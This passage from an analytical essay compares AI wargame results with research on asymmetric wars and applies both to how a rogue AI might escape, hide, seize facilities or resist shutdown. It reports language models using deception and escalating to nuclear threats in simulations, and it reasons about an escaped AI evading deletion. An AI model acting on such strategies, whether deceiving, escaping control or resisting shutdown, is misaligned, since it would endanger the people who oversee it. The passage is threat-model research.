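Forecasting well didn't guarantee a win. In games without a deadline, Claude's predictions of its opponents' actions were off by an average of 85 points on a 1,000-point escalation scale, the smallest error of the three models, and it won all six of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won two of six. In one of these, it was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games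 without a deadline and won six of eight with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

Claude also used commitment and deception in a way consistent with Schelling's ideas. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, which made it look reliable. At middle levels, its actions exceeded its announcements 70 per cent of the time. But when Claude played a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. A strategy that beats a weaker or more cautious opponent may be disastrous when both sides use it.

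The scoring makes these results hard to apply to real crises. Every game had a winner, even when that side had used nuclear weapons to win. By Fearon's reasoning, a victory like that could easily be worth less to the winner than a compromise, so a model with a high win rate could still be making bad decisions.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that we can learn about language models from such games, but very little about how people behave in a crisis. They suggest that the models escalate because they learned from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat or end a war. If Panda and Reddie are right, the models' refusal to concede reflects their training data and is little evidence of how greater intelligence affects behavior in a conflict.

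A larger test supports some of this caution. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 expert-written crisis scenarios, with different countries and wordings. The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in only 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. Each answer was a single recommendation, with no opponent to respond and no game to win, so these figures and Payne's measure different things. But they show that the high rates in Payne's games depend heavily on the situation. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, changing only the order of the options, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. They also cite *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of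 English.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes an experiment in which Xu and other researchers put 12 models in simulated situations where the models could take catastrophic actions. Stronger reasoning did not make them safer.

### When better thinking helps both sides

Experiments with people are more encouraging. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped people by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player in this game gains in the short run by cheating, but both do better if they keep cooperating. The groups cooperated at similar rates at first. With practice, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate nearly all the time, while cooperation declined in the lower-scoring groups.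 The difference was large when players had to weigh a quick gain against a later loss, a choice in which thinking ahead should help.

Their later paper, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2022), studied groups that mixed people with different scores. Lower-scoring players earned more in these groups than they did among themselves, and higher-scoring players earned less. Higher-scoring players also punished cheating more harshly in mixed groups, which seems to have taught the others to cooperate.

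Cooperation has to be conditional to work like this. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even against hostile opponents, which was catastrophic for them, while Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that cheated.

Better thinkers may also take a larger share of what cooperation produces. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate purchases for buyers and sellers. Some models got much better deals for their users than others did, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms. A sale can still benefit both parties when one has the better negotiator. A buyer who pays $90 for something worth $100 to them gains $10, even if a stronger agent would have paid $70. But an agent that pays $110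 leaves its user worse off than no deal would. People dealing with a much more capable AI system would therefore need to be able to recognise and refuse a bad offer.

Repeated cooperation also depends on both players being there for the next round. Fearon compares some conflicts to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Future dealings can't deter either of them from shooting, because a dead opponent can't retaliate. The players in Proto's experiments could lose money by cheating, but they couldn't get rid of the people they had cheated. An AI system that could permanently disable human resistance would be in the gunslingers' position, and the better it was at planning ahead, the more clearly it would see that nobody could punish it afterwards.

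## Asymmetric wars and the mismatch of strategies

To end human resistance permanently, an AI system would have to win something like a war, probably one in which one side has far greater material power. Political scientists call such wars asymmetric conflicts. About 200 have taken place since 1800, and the stronger side has lost more of them than its power would suggest.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

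The standard list comes from Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, an article covering 197 wars, which Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book of the same name extended to 200. It measures a side's power by multiplying the size of its armed forces by its population. Strong states usually have commitments elsewhere, so only half of the strong side's total counts. A war qualifies if the strong side is still at least five times as powerful:

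(strong side's armed forces × population ÷ 2) / (weak side's armed forces × population) ≥ 5

In 1965 the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in its armed forces, while North Vietnam had 19 million people and 256,000 in its forces. The ratio was about 50 to 1.

The threshold is lower than it sounds, since a country just passes with 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times as many soldiers (3.2 × 3.2 is about 10, and half of that is 5). The measure also leaves out technology, training and leadership.

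The strong side won 71.5 per cent of the 200 wars, but its success rate fell in every half-century.

| Period | Wars | Strong side won |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 88.2% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 79.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 65.1% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 48.8% |

Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars, including the Korean War, as losses for the strong side. The last row therefore means that strong sides failed to win about half their wars, and weak sides won outright in fewer than half.

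Results also depend on when each war's outcome is judged. The four periods add up to 141 strong-side wins in 198 wars. They leave out the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, and the overall figure of 71.5 per cent (143 out of 200) is only possible if both count as wins. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's book presents Afghanistan as a war the United States won in a few months, but the Taliban took the country back in 2021.

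### Four pairings of strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on the combination of strategies the two sides use. A direct strategy aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and with them its capacity to fight, while an indirect strategy aims to destroy the enemy's will to fight.

Arreguín-Toft assumes that the strong side attacks. It can do so directly, with an ordinary invasion, or indirectly, through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mostly by attacking civilians. The weak side can defend itself directly, with an army that tries to stop the invaders, or indirectly, with guerrillas who avoid battle and slowly wear the invaders down. Guerrillas need somewhere to hide, such as mountains or a friendly neighbour's territory, and a population willing to give them food and information.

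| Strong side | Weak side | Expected winner | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attack | Direct defence | Strong | Italy in Ethiopia, 1935–36 |
| Direct attack | Guerrilla warfare | Weak | American sweeps in South Vietnam |
| Barbarism | Direct defence | Weak | American bombing of North Vietnam, 1965–68 |
| Barbarism | Guerrilla warfare | Strong | Russia in the Caucasus, 1830–59 |

*The Only War We've Got*, Warbird Forum's review of the book, gives the war in Ethiopia as the plainest example of a direct attack on a direct defence. Ethiopian warriors drew up for battle against a modern army and lost within a year. When both sides fight the same kind of war, the stronger side is free to use its strength.

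American troops in South Vietnam tried to find and destroy guerrilla units, but the guerrillas mostly avoided open battle. The troops relied on artillery and air strikes, which killed many civilians and turned villagers against the Americans. Each year without a victory also reduced support for the war in the United States, where people had expected a quick win.

The bombing of North Vietnam was meant to break its will to support those guerrillas. North Vietnam defended itself directly, with fighter aircraft, radar and missiles. The bombing made its people more determined, and reports by Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, indicated that the destroyed targets had no military value.

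The Murids, Muslim fighters in the Caucasus who included the Chechens, raided Russian columns and then vanished into beech forests. The Russians eventually cut the forests down. By 1859 they could bring heavy artillery up to the mountain strongholds, and resistance soon collapsed. Guerrilla warfare depends on some restraint by the enemy and fails against an army willing to destroy the guerrillas' hiding places or the people who support them.

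The strong side won 76.8 per cent of the 151 wars in which the two sides' approaches matched and 36.4 per cent of the 22 in which they differed. Mismatched wars lasted 4.86 years on average, compared with 2.69 for matched ones. Arreguín-Toft treats this delay as the main reason the weak win. The Murid war fits this pattern poorly, because it counts as matched but lasted 29 years.

Arreguín-Toft argues that the success rate fell because states copy whatever worked for others like them. After the Second World War, the great powers built tank armies to fight each other in Europe, while rebels in Asia and elsewhere copied Mao Zedong's guerrilla campaign in China. Mismatched wars rose from 5.9 per cent of the total in 1800–49 to 22.2 per cent in 1950–98. An essay from the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences suggests that weak sides have kept gaining since then, though it gives no count.

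### How much the mismatch explains

The difference between 77 and 36 per cent is large and very unlikely to be due to chance. But 22 wars is a small sample, so the weak side's true success rate in such wars could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 80 per cent.

Mismatches also explain only a small part of the trend. Their share rose by about 16 percentage points, and a mismatch lowers the strong side's chance of winning by about 40 points. Multiplying the two gives a fall of just under 7 points, but the strong side's success rate fell by 39.

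Something besides mismatched strategies must have helped weak sides, because strong sides won 93 per cent of matched wars in 1800–49 but only 68 per cent in 1950–2003. The doctoral researcher Adrien Schu points out this decline in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a critical review of the book. Schu also asks why only the weak should learn from others' wars, when strong states could study their own defeats just as easily.

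In 35 of the 49 wars where the weak side avoided defeat, there was no mismatch of strategies. In some of those 35, the weak side had a better army than its larger enemy. The list counts Japan as the weak side when it beat China in 1895 and Russia in 1905, and Israel as the weak side in the Six-Day War of 1967, which it won by direct attack. These results don't fit the theory well, but they are evidence that skill and organisation can beat numbers in an open fight.

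Vietnam is also a difficult case for the theory. American forces fought guerrillas, bombed the North, and won pitched battles against regular North Vietnamese units. They also ran the Phoenix programme, which killed many of the guerrillas' leaders and which Arreguín-Toft classes as mild barbarism. The United States won both of its matched contests and lost both mismatched ones, as the theory predicts. Arreguín-Toft concludes that it had defeated the North militarily by 1969, yet it withdrew in 1973. Schu objects that each side's willingness to continue then decided the war, not how their strategies fitted together. Arreguín-Toft answers that unwillingness matters only when victory takes longer than expected, and that mismatches cause the delay.

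The Soviet war in Afghanistan is harder to reconcile with the theory of mismatched strategies. Soviet forces turned to barbarism against the guerrillas, which under the theory should have won them the war. They seriously damaged many rebel groups but still withdrew in defeat.

### Strategies that nobody chose at random

A classification made after a war can be biased towards the result. In the South African War of 1899–1902, the Boers first fought the British directly. After losing the capital of one of their two republics, their commanders narrowly decided to continue as guerrillas. The British responded by putting Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and eventually won. Arreguín-Toft classifies wars like this by their final phase, so this one counts as a war of matched strategies that the strong side won.

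Arreguín-Toft argues that the rule makes the theory harder to confirm, because it hides the strong side's earlier failures. But it could also make the theory easier to confirm, since a strong side that keeps changing strategy until one works is recorded under the strategy that worked. When Arreguín-Toft counted each phase separately, weak sides won 23 per cent of matched phases and 78 per cent of mismatched ones, a larger difference than for whole wars. Some wars are also hard to classify. A note in the article classifies Vietnam as mismatched, while the appendix lists it as matched.

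A deeper problem is that sides choose a strategy partly because they expect it to work. France considered guerrilla warfare after Prussia destroyed its main army in 1870, and it had both places to hide and a friendly population, but it surrendered because it didn't want to lose Paris. People who take up guerrilla warfare are therefore often unusually willing to suffer for their cause, and that willingness might win them the war under another strategy too.

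The list also omits every dispute in which the weak side gave in without a fight. Suppose 100 weak states receive demands from strong ones. Seventy give in, and the other 30 fight because they have mountains, allies or a determined population. If 9 of those 30 win, the recorded success rate for weak states will be 30 per cent, even though only 9 per cent of the threatened states resisted successfully. But strong states also avoid wars they expect to lose, which makes the recorded rate too low, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

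Help from abroad could explain some of the weak side's wins, because foreign weapons make guerrillas stronger than one would expect from their numbers. But Arreguín-Toft found that weak sides without any outside support were still about three times as likely to win a mismatched war as a matched one. Outside support therefore doesn't account for the pattern, though it may still matter a great deal.

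The purpose of the wars changed too. Many in the nineteenth century were conquests, while many after 1945 were attempts by European states to keep colonies that wanted independence. The article's appendix lists nine such wars that began after 1949, fought by France, Britain and Portugal, which won only one, in Kenya. Without those nine, the strong side's success rate for the period rises from 48 to 57 per cent. That is still far below the nineteenth-century rate, so the end of empire explains only part of the decline. Arreguín-Toft replies that a colonial power's advantage in strength should have counted in these wars as in any others.

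### Why modern armies struggle against guerrillas

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage against the Machines*, criticise Arreguín-Toft for combining guerrilla wars with conventional ones, for choosing an arbitrary power ratio, and for not controlling for other differences between the wars. They also object that nobody can measure a side's strategy reliably before the war. Their own dataset covers 286 wars against guerrillas between 1800 and 2005.

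The decline appears there too. Great powers defeated guerrillas in 81 per cent of wars before the First World War and 40 per cent afterwards. For other states, the figures were 80 and 33 per cent. The true decline may be steeper, because some nineteenth-century states probably destroyed rebel groups so completely that no usable record survives.

The early figures show a century in which guerrilla warfare usually failed against stronger armies, which is evidence against the view that it reliably defeats them. Arreguín-Toft could reply that many nineteenth-century armies used barbarism. Lyall and Wilson agree that these armies were often brutal, but attribute their success to knowing whom to target.

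Before 1914, armies got most of their food from the places where they fought, usually by force, so soldiers dealt with local people every day and learned who was feuding with whom and who might inform on the rebels. Modern armies bring their fuel, spare parts and food from abroad, live on large bases and travel in armoured vehicles. They meet fewer local people, so they are worse at telling guerrillas from civilians. If they then punish the wrong people, the guerrillas gain recruits.

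Lyall and Wilson divided armies since 1918 into four groups by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle. The most mechanised group's expected chance of winning was about 50 per cent lower than the least mechanised group's (95 per cent confidence interval 7 to 89), after allowing for factors such as terrain, type of government and foreign support for the rebels. More mechanised armies did worse even within the same decade, so the result doesn't simply reflect the passing of time. After 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. But states may send helicopters mainly to wars that are already going badly, which would produce the same pattern.

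Substantial foreign support for the rebels cut a state's chance of winning by 87 per cent, and being a foreign occupier cut it by 59 per cent. Rough terrain made no measurable difference.

Lyall and Wilson also compared two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04, a comparison they call suggestive. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per armoured vehicle. The 101st Airborne Division had 68 per vehicle, mostly unarmoured Humvees, and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mainly on foot. The task force that included the 4th averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles, even though it had 35,000 soldiers and the 101st had 20,000. The 101st learned much more about local people and had more success against the rebels. But the 4th's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace, and most of the evidence comes from internal documents and 25 soldiers and marines.

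Later evidence for the mechanism is mixed. Mehrl (2023), in *Rage and the Machines*, found no relationship between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed in conflicts from 1989 to 2016. If mechanised armies were using force indiscriminately, we would expect them to kill more civilians. But they might still arrest or humiliate more of the wrong people, or their better weapons might offset their poorer information.

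### Choosing a strategy as a test of skill

None of these studies measures intelligence. Under Arreguín-Toft's theory, though, intelligence could help, because each side gains by correctly predicting the other's strategy. The strong side wants the strategies to match and the weak side wants them to differ, as in the game of matching pennies.

Suppose the strong side wins 77 per cent of matched wars and 36 per cent of mismatched ones, and that these rates reflect the effect of strategy alone. If each side chose its strategy by tossing a coin, half the wars would be matched and the weak side would win about 43 per cent of them all. The weak side would win 64 per cent if it could always predict its enemy's choice, and 23 per cent if its enemy could always predict its own. Perfect foresight about strategy would therefore raise either side's chance of winning by about 20 percentage points, which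 is a large advantage, but the other side would still win some of the time.

As in matching pennies, a side could protect itself from a smarter opponent by choosing its strategy at random. Real armies can't easily do this, since a tank division takes years to build and everyone can see it. North Vietnam came close by keeping both a regular army and a guerrilla force, which let it change approach faster than the Americans could. A software system might switch even faster.

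Weak sides seem to have rarely used their best option. Only 22 of the 173 wars with a known pairing of strategies were mismatched, about 13 per cent, whereas choosing strategies at random would produce 50 per cent. Perhaps most weak sides chose badly, and a cleverer one would do better than the record suggests. But many probably lacked hiding places or popular support, which cleverness alone wouldn't have supplied.

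### Which side an AI would resemble

If humans are the strong side, their chance of winning is 88 per cent based on the data from 1800–49 and 49 per cent based on the data from 1950–99. If they are the weak side, it is at most 12 per cent based on the earlier data. The dataset can therefore support very different forecasts, depending on whether the AI system is the strong or the weak side and which period is the better guide.

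The measure of power can't be used to answer the first question, because an AI system with no citizens or soldiers would score zero no matter how many computers it controlled.

An AI system that had just escaped from a laboratory would look most like a guerrilla force, because it would be weaker than the world's armies, avoid open battle and hide on other people's computers. Its enemies would have to separate the hostile copies from ordinary software, which is a version of the problem that Lyall and Wilson describe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which participants advised the American president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Many thought that if a rogue AI was responsible,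 it might have spread too far for any response to work well.

People could destroy the hiding places, as the Russians did in the Caucasus. For an AI system these would be data centres and networks, which hospitals, banks and power companies also need. Destroying them would harm the side that did it, so governments might hesitate until it was too late.

An escaped system would also lack some of the advantages that helped guerrillas after 1945. Many of them fought a foreign power that could go home, but humanity can't leave Earth. This matters a great deal if, as the political scientist Andrew Mack argued, strong sides lose small wars mainly because they care less about winning. Guerrillas have also usually been trying to make an enemy leave. North Vietnam never had to conquer the United States, whereas a system seeking control of the world would have to defeat its enemies where they live.

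If people had already handed their factories, weapons and communications over to AI systems, the roles would be reversed and humans would be the guerrillas. They would have numbers, local knowledge and places to hide, but they couldn't count on the stronger side's restraint, which guerrillas depend on. The AI systems might have no voters to tire of a long war and no soldiers' families to protest. They might also know more about the population than any modern army, because they could read messages and watch cameras everywhere. The wars of the nineteenth century, which the stronger side usually won, might then be the better guide.

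Brutality works less well for a ruler who needs people's cooperation. French forces used torture to defeat the rebels in Algiers in 1957, and the public reaction in France and Algeria helped end French rule within a few years. An AI system could face similar resistance if it still depended on human workers to run its power stations, but not if it had enough robots to do the work.

Neither comparison allows for a system that starts weak and becomes strong. Arreguín-Toft left out the few wars in which the balance of forces moved dramatically towards equality, because those wars were no longer asymmetric. An AI system that copied itself, earned money and took over machines during the conflict would be fighting that kind of war.

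## Resolve, war aims and the need for compliance

The United States withdrew its army from Vietnam in 1973 without ever using most of its power there. At the height of the ground war in 1968, it had about half a million troops in the country, roughly a quarter of one per cent of the American population. North Vietnam couldn't invade the United States, so nothing on the battlefield prevented the Americans from sending more. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, looked for the explanation in what each side stood to lose.

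### Total for one side, limited for the other

People whose country is under occupation can lose everything, so the war comes before all their other aims. Mack calls such a war total. The same war is limited for the occupying power, because the enemy can't threaten its survival. Its government has to justify spending money on the war rather than on other things, and its conscripts want to know why they should risk their lives. A quick victory ends the war before these arguments get far, but in a long war they use up the government's time and support.

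The stronger country can give up a war without developing any sympathy for its enemy. Most French people disliked the Algerian rebels, and turned against the war mainly because of its toll on France. When the fighting began in 1954, the interior minister, François Mitterrand, declared that the only negotiation was war. Seven and a half years later, President de Gaulle granted all the rebels' original demands, and most French people supported him.

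To win like this, the weaker side has to avoid destruction and keep inflicting losses. Henry Kissinger wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose," while a conventional army loses if it does not win. Mack judges battles by their effect on politics in the stronger country. In 1954 Vietnamese forces destroyed a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu that contained only 3 per cent of the French troops in Indochina, and the French government lost the will to send more. The Tet offensive of 1968 led President Johnson not to seek another term, and for the first time the government refused its generals' request for reinforcements, even though American commanders could count the offensive as a heavy defeat for the communists by the number of dead.

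The stronger side also faces a dilemma in deploying its troops. If it spreads them out to control territory, the guerrillas can attack small units, and if it concentrates its troops, it leaves other areas unguarded. More troops would help with both problems but would increase opposition at home.

Low stakes alone don't make a strong side lose. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000, but after 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 troops and lost. Indochina wasn't essential to France's survival in either period, so the main change was that the Vietnamese had learned to resist without being destroyed.

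### How well Mack's argument holds up

Mack draws mostly on wars that the stronger side lost, and notes that each divided the stronger country. But the Mau Mau rebels in 1950s Kenya posed no threat to Britain itself, and Britain still defeated them. Limited wars can therefore end either way, so something else must explain which ones the stronger side loses.

Mack argues that dictatorships can lose patience with a war too, because their rulers also compete over resources. He gives the example of Portugal, which was fighting to keep its African colonies and tolerated no public opposition. Some younger members of the Portuguese elite wanted closer ties with western Europe and saw the wars as an obstacle. In 1974, after Mack had finished most of the article, a coup brought down the regime, and the new government soon gave up the colonies.

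In a conclusion written after the coup, Mack predicted that Britain would leave Northern Ireland too, and that the only questions were when and how. Britain continued its military operation there for another three decades, and Northern Ireland is still part of the United Kingdom. The pressure to withdraw that Mack described is real, but a government can resist it for decades.

Mack makes an exception for settlers, such as the white populations of Algeria and Rhodesia. They could lose their whole position, so he expected them to fight with far less restraint than the country they came from. White Rhodesians held out for about fifteen years after declaring independence in 1965, and white South Africans kept power until 1994. Both groups gave up power in settlements that left them alive and with most of their property. A side that could lose everything may still concede if an agreement lets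 it keep some of what it has.

### What force can and cannot achieve

The political scientist Patricia Sullivan asks what the strong side is trying to achieve. The University of Georgia's *Study finds that weaker nations prevail in 39 percent of military conflicts* describes her analysis of all 122 wars and military interventions since the Second World War in which the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia, China, Britain or France fought a weaker opponent. The major power failed to achieve its objective in 39 per cent of these conflicts.

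Sullivan placed each objective on a scale from brute-force aims, which an army can achieve whatever the enemy wants, such as driving Iraqi troops out of Kuwait, to aims that need the target's compliance, such as getting Iraqis to support a new government. An army can kill insurgents, but others will replace them as long as the population supports the insurgency. Her statistical model also included whether the opponent was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group, and whether each side had allies.

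| War and objective | Chance of success in Sullivan's model |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–88 | 7% |
| United States in Iraq, maintaining a new government without popular support | Just under 26% |
| United States in Iraq, removing Saddam Hussein's regime | Almost 70% |
| United States in the Gulf War, 1991 | 93% |

The model correctly classified about 80 per cent of the 122 conflicts. Always predicting a win for the major power would have been correct for about 61 per cent, or about 23 fewer conflicts. The improvement is useful, but most of these wars were over before Sullivan built the model, and explaining past wars is easier than predicting new ones.

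The lower Iraq figure was a forecast made during the war. Sullivan expected the war to last about ten years. American troops left after nearly nine, but it is hard to say whether they had succeeded. The government they had supported was still in office, but in 2014 it lost large parts of the country to Islamic State and needed American help to recover them.

The Scholars Strategy Network's summary of Patricia L. Sullivan's publications gives success rates for each kind of aim. In her 2008 article, interventions with brute-force aims lasted 15 months on average and 75 per cent succeeded, while those that depended on compliance lasted 36 months and fewer than half succeeded. In her 2007 article, *War Aims and War Outcomes*, weak opponents thwarted major powers with compliance-dependent aims almost two-thirds of the time, leaving the major powers a success rate of a little over one third.

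Uncertainty about costs explains part of the difference. *At What Price Victory?* (Sullivan, 2008) argues that states withdraw when a war turns out to cost more than they are willing to pay. Suppose a government would pay up to 100, on some scale of lives and money, for either of two aims. Driving out an army will cost either 70 or 90, and pacifying a population will cost either 10 or 150, with each outcome equally likely. Both wars cost 80 on average, so both look worth starting. The government always wins the first, but half the time in the second it spends 10, finds that victory would cost another 140, and withdraws.

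A real government can't learn the costs of a war so easily. Sullivan points out that when these costs are very uncertain, a state has to fight for longer before it can estimate them accurately. It may therefore incur heavy costs in a war it would never have started if it had known them in advance.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

In Vietnam and Algeria, the strong side had little at stake and also needed compliance, so the two explanations make the same prediction. Wars where their predictions differ are more useful for testing one against the other.

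| War | Was the strong side's survival at stake? | Did its aim need compliance? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States in Vietnam | No | Yes | Failed |
| France in Algeria | No | Yes | Failed |
| United States and allies in Kuwait, 1991 | No | No | Succeeded |
| United States and allies overthrowing Saddam Hussein, 2003 | No | No | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union in Hungary, 1956 | No, but it had strong security interests | Yes | Succeeded |
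| Soviet Union in Czechoslovakia, 1968 | No, but it had strong security interests | Yes | Succeeded |

According to the University of Georgia, Sullivan considers the 1991 Gulf War a problem for explanations based on resolve, because many analysts had expected a hard fight against a determined Iraqi army. But Iraq was defending a conquest, and its survival was not directly at stake. The 2003 invasion is a better test, and it shows that having more at stake is of little use to a side that the enemy can destroy quickly. Saddam Hussein's government was fighting for its existence against countries that were not, and it fell in about three weeks.

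Hungary and Czechoslovakia do not fit easily with the idea that the need for compliance is the main obstacle. The Soviet Union needed obedient governments in both countries, and it kept them until 1989. Mack attributes its persistence to strong interests, although its survival was not at stake. Czechoslovakia lay on the route from western Europe to the Soviet border, and its reforms might have spread to other communist states. The Soviet Union also crushed the resistance quickly and could govern through local communist parties.

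Sullivan's theory better identifies the wars a strong side will win quickly, and Mack's helps to explain which side gives up when a war drags on. The theories are compatible, because compliance takes time to secure and a long war gives opposition time to grow. Sullivan's 2012 book, *Who Wins?*, also combines them. Strong states almost always succeed when their ground forces directly seize territory or overthrow a regime, and tolerance for losses matters more when the aims are less tangible.

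Sullivan also responds to Arreguín-Toft, who attributes many defeats to mismatched strategies. Sullivan argues that powerful states can absorb the losses from a bad strategy and switch to another more easily than weak states can, so a bad strategy alone shouldn't defeat them.

Of these factors, aims are probably the easiest to identify in advance, since governments usually announce them. But governments also change their aims during a war, or announce several at once. Resolve is harder to identify in advance because people tend to judge it by who gave up, which makes it easy to explain any result afterwards.

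### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. In *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, the Reuters journalist Andy Sullivan (2026) lists President Trump's objectives, which ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Bombing can destroy missiles, but ensuring that Iran never has a nuclear weapon requires either that every future Iranian government refrain from building one or that someone remain ready to stop it by force.

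*Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) describes how Iran prepared for such a war. From 2005 it planned a decentralised command that could keep fighting after losing its leaders, and the system survived the killing of the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran aimed to last long enough to inflict damage by attacking the Gulf states and closing the Strait of Hormuz, a vital shipping route. American planners had identified this risk decades earlier, but the administration underestimated Iran's willingness to take the step. After a preliminary peace deal in June, Iran continued its attacks and charged ships a toll.

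The United States had a harder task in the strait than Iran did. To keep the strait open, the United States had to make shipowners confident enough to use it day after day, while Iran could frighten them off with occasional attacks.

In November, Schmitt (2026) judged in *The Iran War* that the United States had won nearly every military engagement but was losing the war. A month earlier, Froman's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* had called the record "decidedly mixed". The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War*, by contrast, argued in June that Iran was still losing in the long run. It is too early to call the war an American defeat, but months of superiority in combat had not secured the political aims. Mack's theory fits the United States better than Israel, which regarded the war as a fight for its own existence.

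### Destroying, seizing and governing

An AI system trying to take power could have any of several aims, and they differ in how much they require from people.

| Aim | What the system needs from people | How people could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy humanity's ability to resist | Nothing, once it has the means | Keep it from getting the means |
| Seize data centres and power stations | Nothing at the moment of seizure | Defend them or switch them off |
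| Keep those facilities running | Skilled work every day, unless machines can do it | Strike or sabotage the equipment |
| Govern the population | Lasting obedience from most people | Refuse orders and organise |

A system that seized a data centre would soon need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, all of which people currently provide. The American army faced a similar problem in Baghdad in 2003, when it had taken the city and then had to run it. Until machines could do the essential work, a system that destroyed humanity would lose what it needed to keep running, although this wouldn't deter a system that didn't care whether it survived.

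The protection that human labour gives will probably weaken unevenly. If machines can do 95 per cent of the work at a power station and the other 5 per cent is indispensable, the system still depends on the people who do it, but it needs to pay, threaten or deceive far fewer people.

Compliance can also be easy to obtain. France's 15,000 soldiers in Indochina could never have coerced millions of people all resisting at once. People who work for an ordinary wage, without knowing that an AI system controls their employer, have no reason to resist. Mack observes that military repression often creates the unity it is meant to prevent, as when French violence in Algeria won the rebels mass support. An AI system that avoided visible force might never provoke that reaction.

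How people respond would depend on what they thought surrender meant. Mack notes that most people in occupied Europe during the Second World War at first considered surrender more practical than resistance. Communists often led the resistance, since surrender meant extermination for them. An AI system that set out to destroy humanity would need the least compliance, but it would give everyone who recognised the aim a reason to fight. One that aimed to rule would need much more cooperation and could get some of it by offering tolerable terms.

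### Whether an AI system would give up

An AI system has no voters. Many American soldiers deserted or refused orders late in the Vietnam War, but the machines an AI system used as soldiers might not. Losing a copy of itself would do it little harm if it had others. A war of attrition that worked against France or the United States might therefore fail against it.

However, a government can abandon a war without being tired of it. The states in Sullivan's account withdraw because victory would take more than it is worth to them, and a system that never tired could withdraw for the same reason. Nobody knows how much control would be worth to it. Several systems with different aims could also disagree about whether victory was worth what it would take, as Portugal's rulers did even though they didn't have to answer to voters.

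If defeat meant permanent shutdown, a system that wanted to keep operating would be more like Mack's settlers, and might accept almost any losses to avoid it. People could make the system less determined by offering terms that let it continue to exist, but they would face the commitment problem described earlier, because the system might use the peace to grow stronger.

Humans would also be fighting for survival, so they shouldn't lose patience as a distant colonial power does. Britain suspended elections and formed a coalition government when it faced Nazi Germany. But Mack's argument depends on the stakes people perceive, and they may not recognise a threat to their survival at first. If an escaped system seemed to be another source of fraud and hacking, governments would weigh the cost of shutting down data centres against the harm they could see, and could fight only a limited war even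 though their opponent was fighting a total one.

### What each side must achieve

An AI system and a guerrilla force would have to achieve different things to win, and so would their opponents.

| Conflict | The weaker side wins if | The stronger side wins if |
|---|---|---|
| Guerrillas against a foreign army | They survive until the army leaves | It destroys them or wins over the population |
| Escaped AI system against governments | It survives and later gains control | They delete every copy or keep the system too weak to take control |
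| People against an AI system already in power | They regain control | It prevents them from regaining control |

An escaped system whose only goal was to keep running could win like a guerrilla force, by hiding until people stopped looking. If its goal was control, survival would only give it more time to try. Governments might not have to find every copy. They could tolerate a few hidden ones, as they tolerate some computer viruses, provided that none could get enough computing power to be dangerous.

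Containing a system like this would also require compliance, mostly from other people. Every country with large data centres would have to keep the system off them year after year, including countries that might profit from running it. Deleting all the copies is closer to a brute-force aim, but governments would have to find them first.

If an AI system had taken power, people couldn't win by outlasting it, because it would have no home country to withdraw to. They might still win concessions while the system depended on their work.

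A stalemate helps Mack's guerrillas because their enemy's patience runs out, but it would help an escaped system seeking control only if the system could grow faster than people's defences improved. Growing would take computers, electricity and money, and the more of these the system used, the harder it would be to hide.

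## What can enlarge a capability advantage

An AI system in conflict with people might be able to copy itself, invent new technology, persuade people on the other side to help it, or delay the conflict until its opponents are weaker. Each of these could enlarge its advantage well beyond what games with fixed rules show, since a chess engine that starts without its queen can't do anything comparable.

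### Numbers without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky argues on Cold Takes that AI systems no cleverer than people could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already have the computers to run a huge number of copies:

copies that can run for a year = calculations used in training / calculations one copy needs in a year

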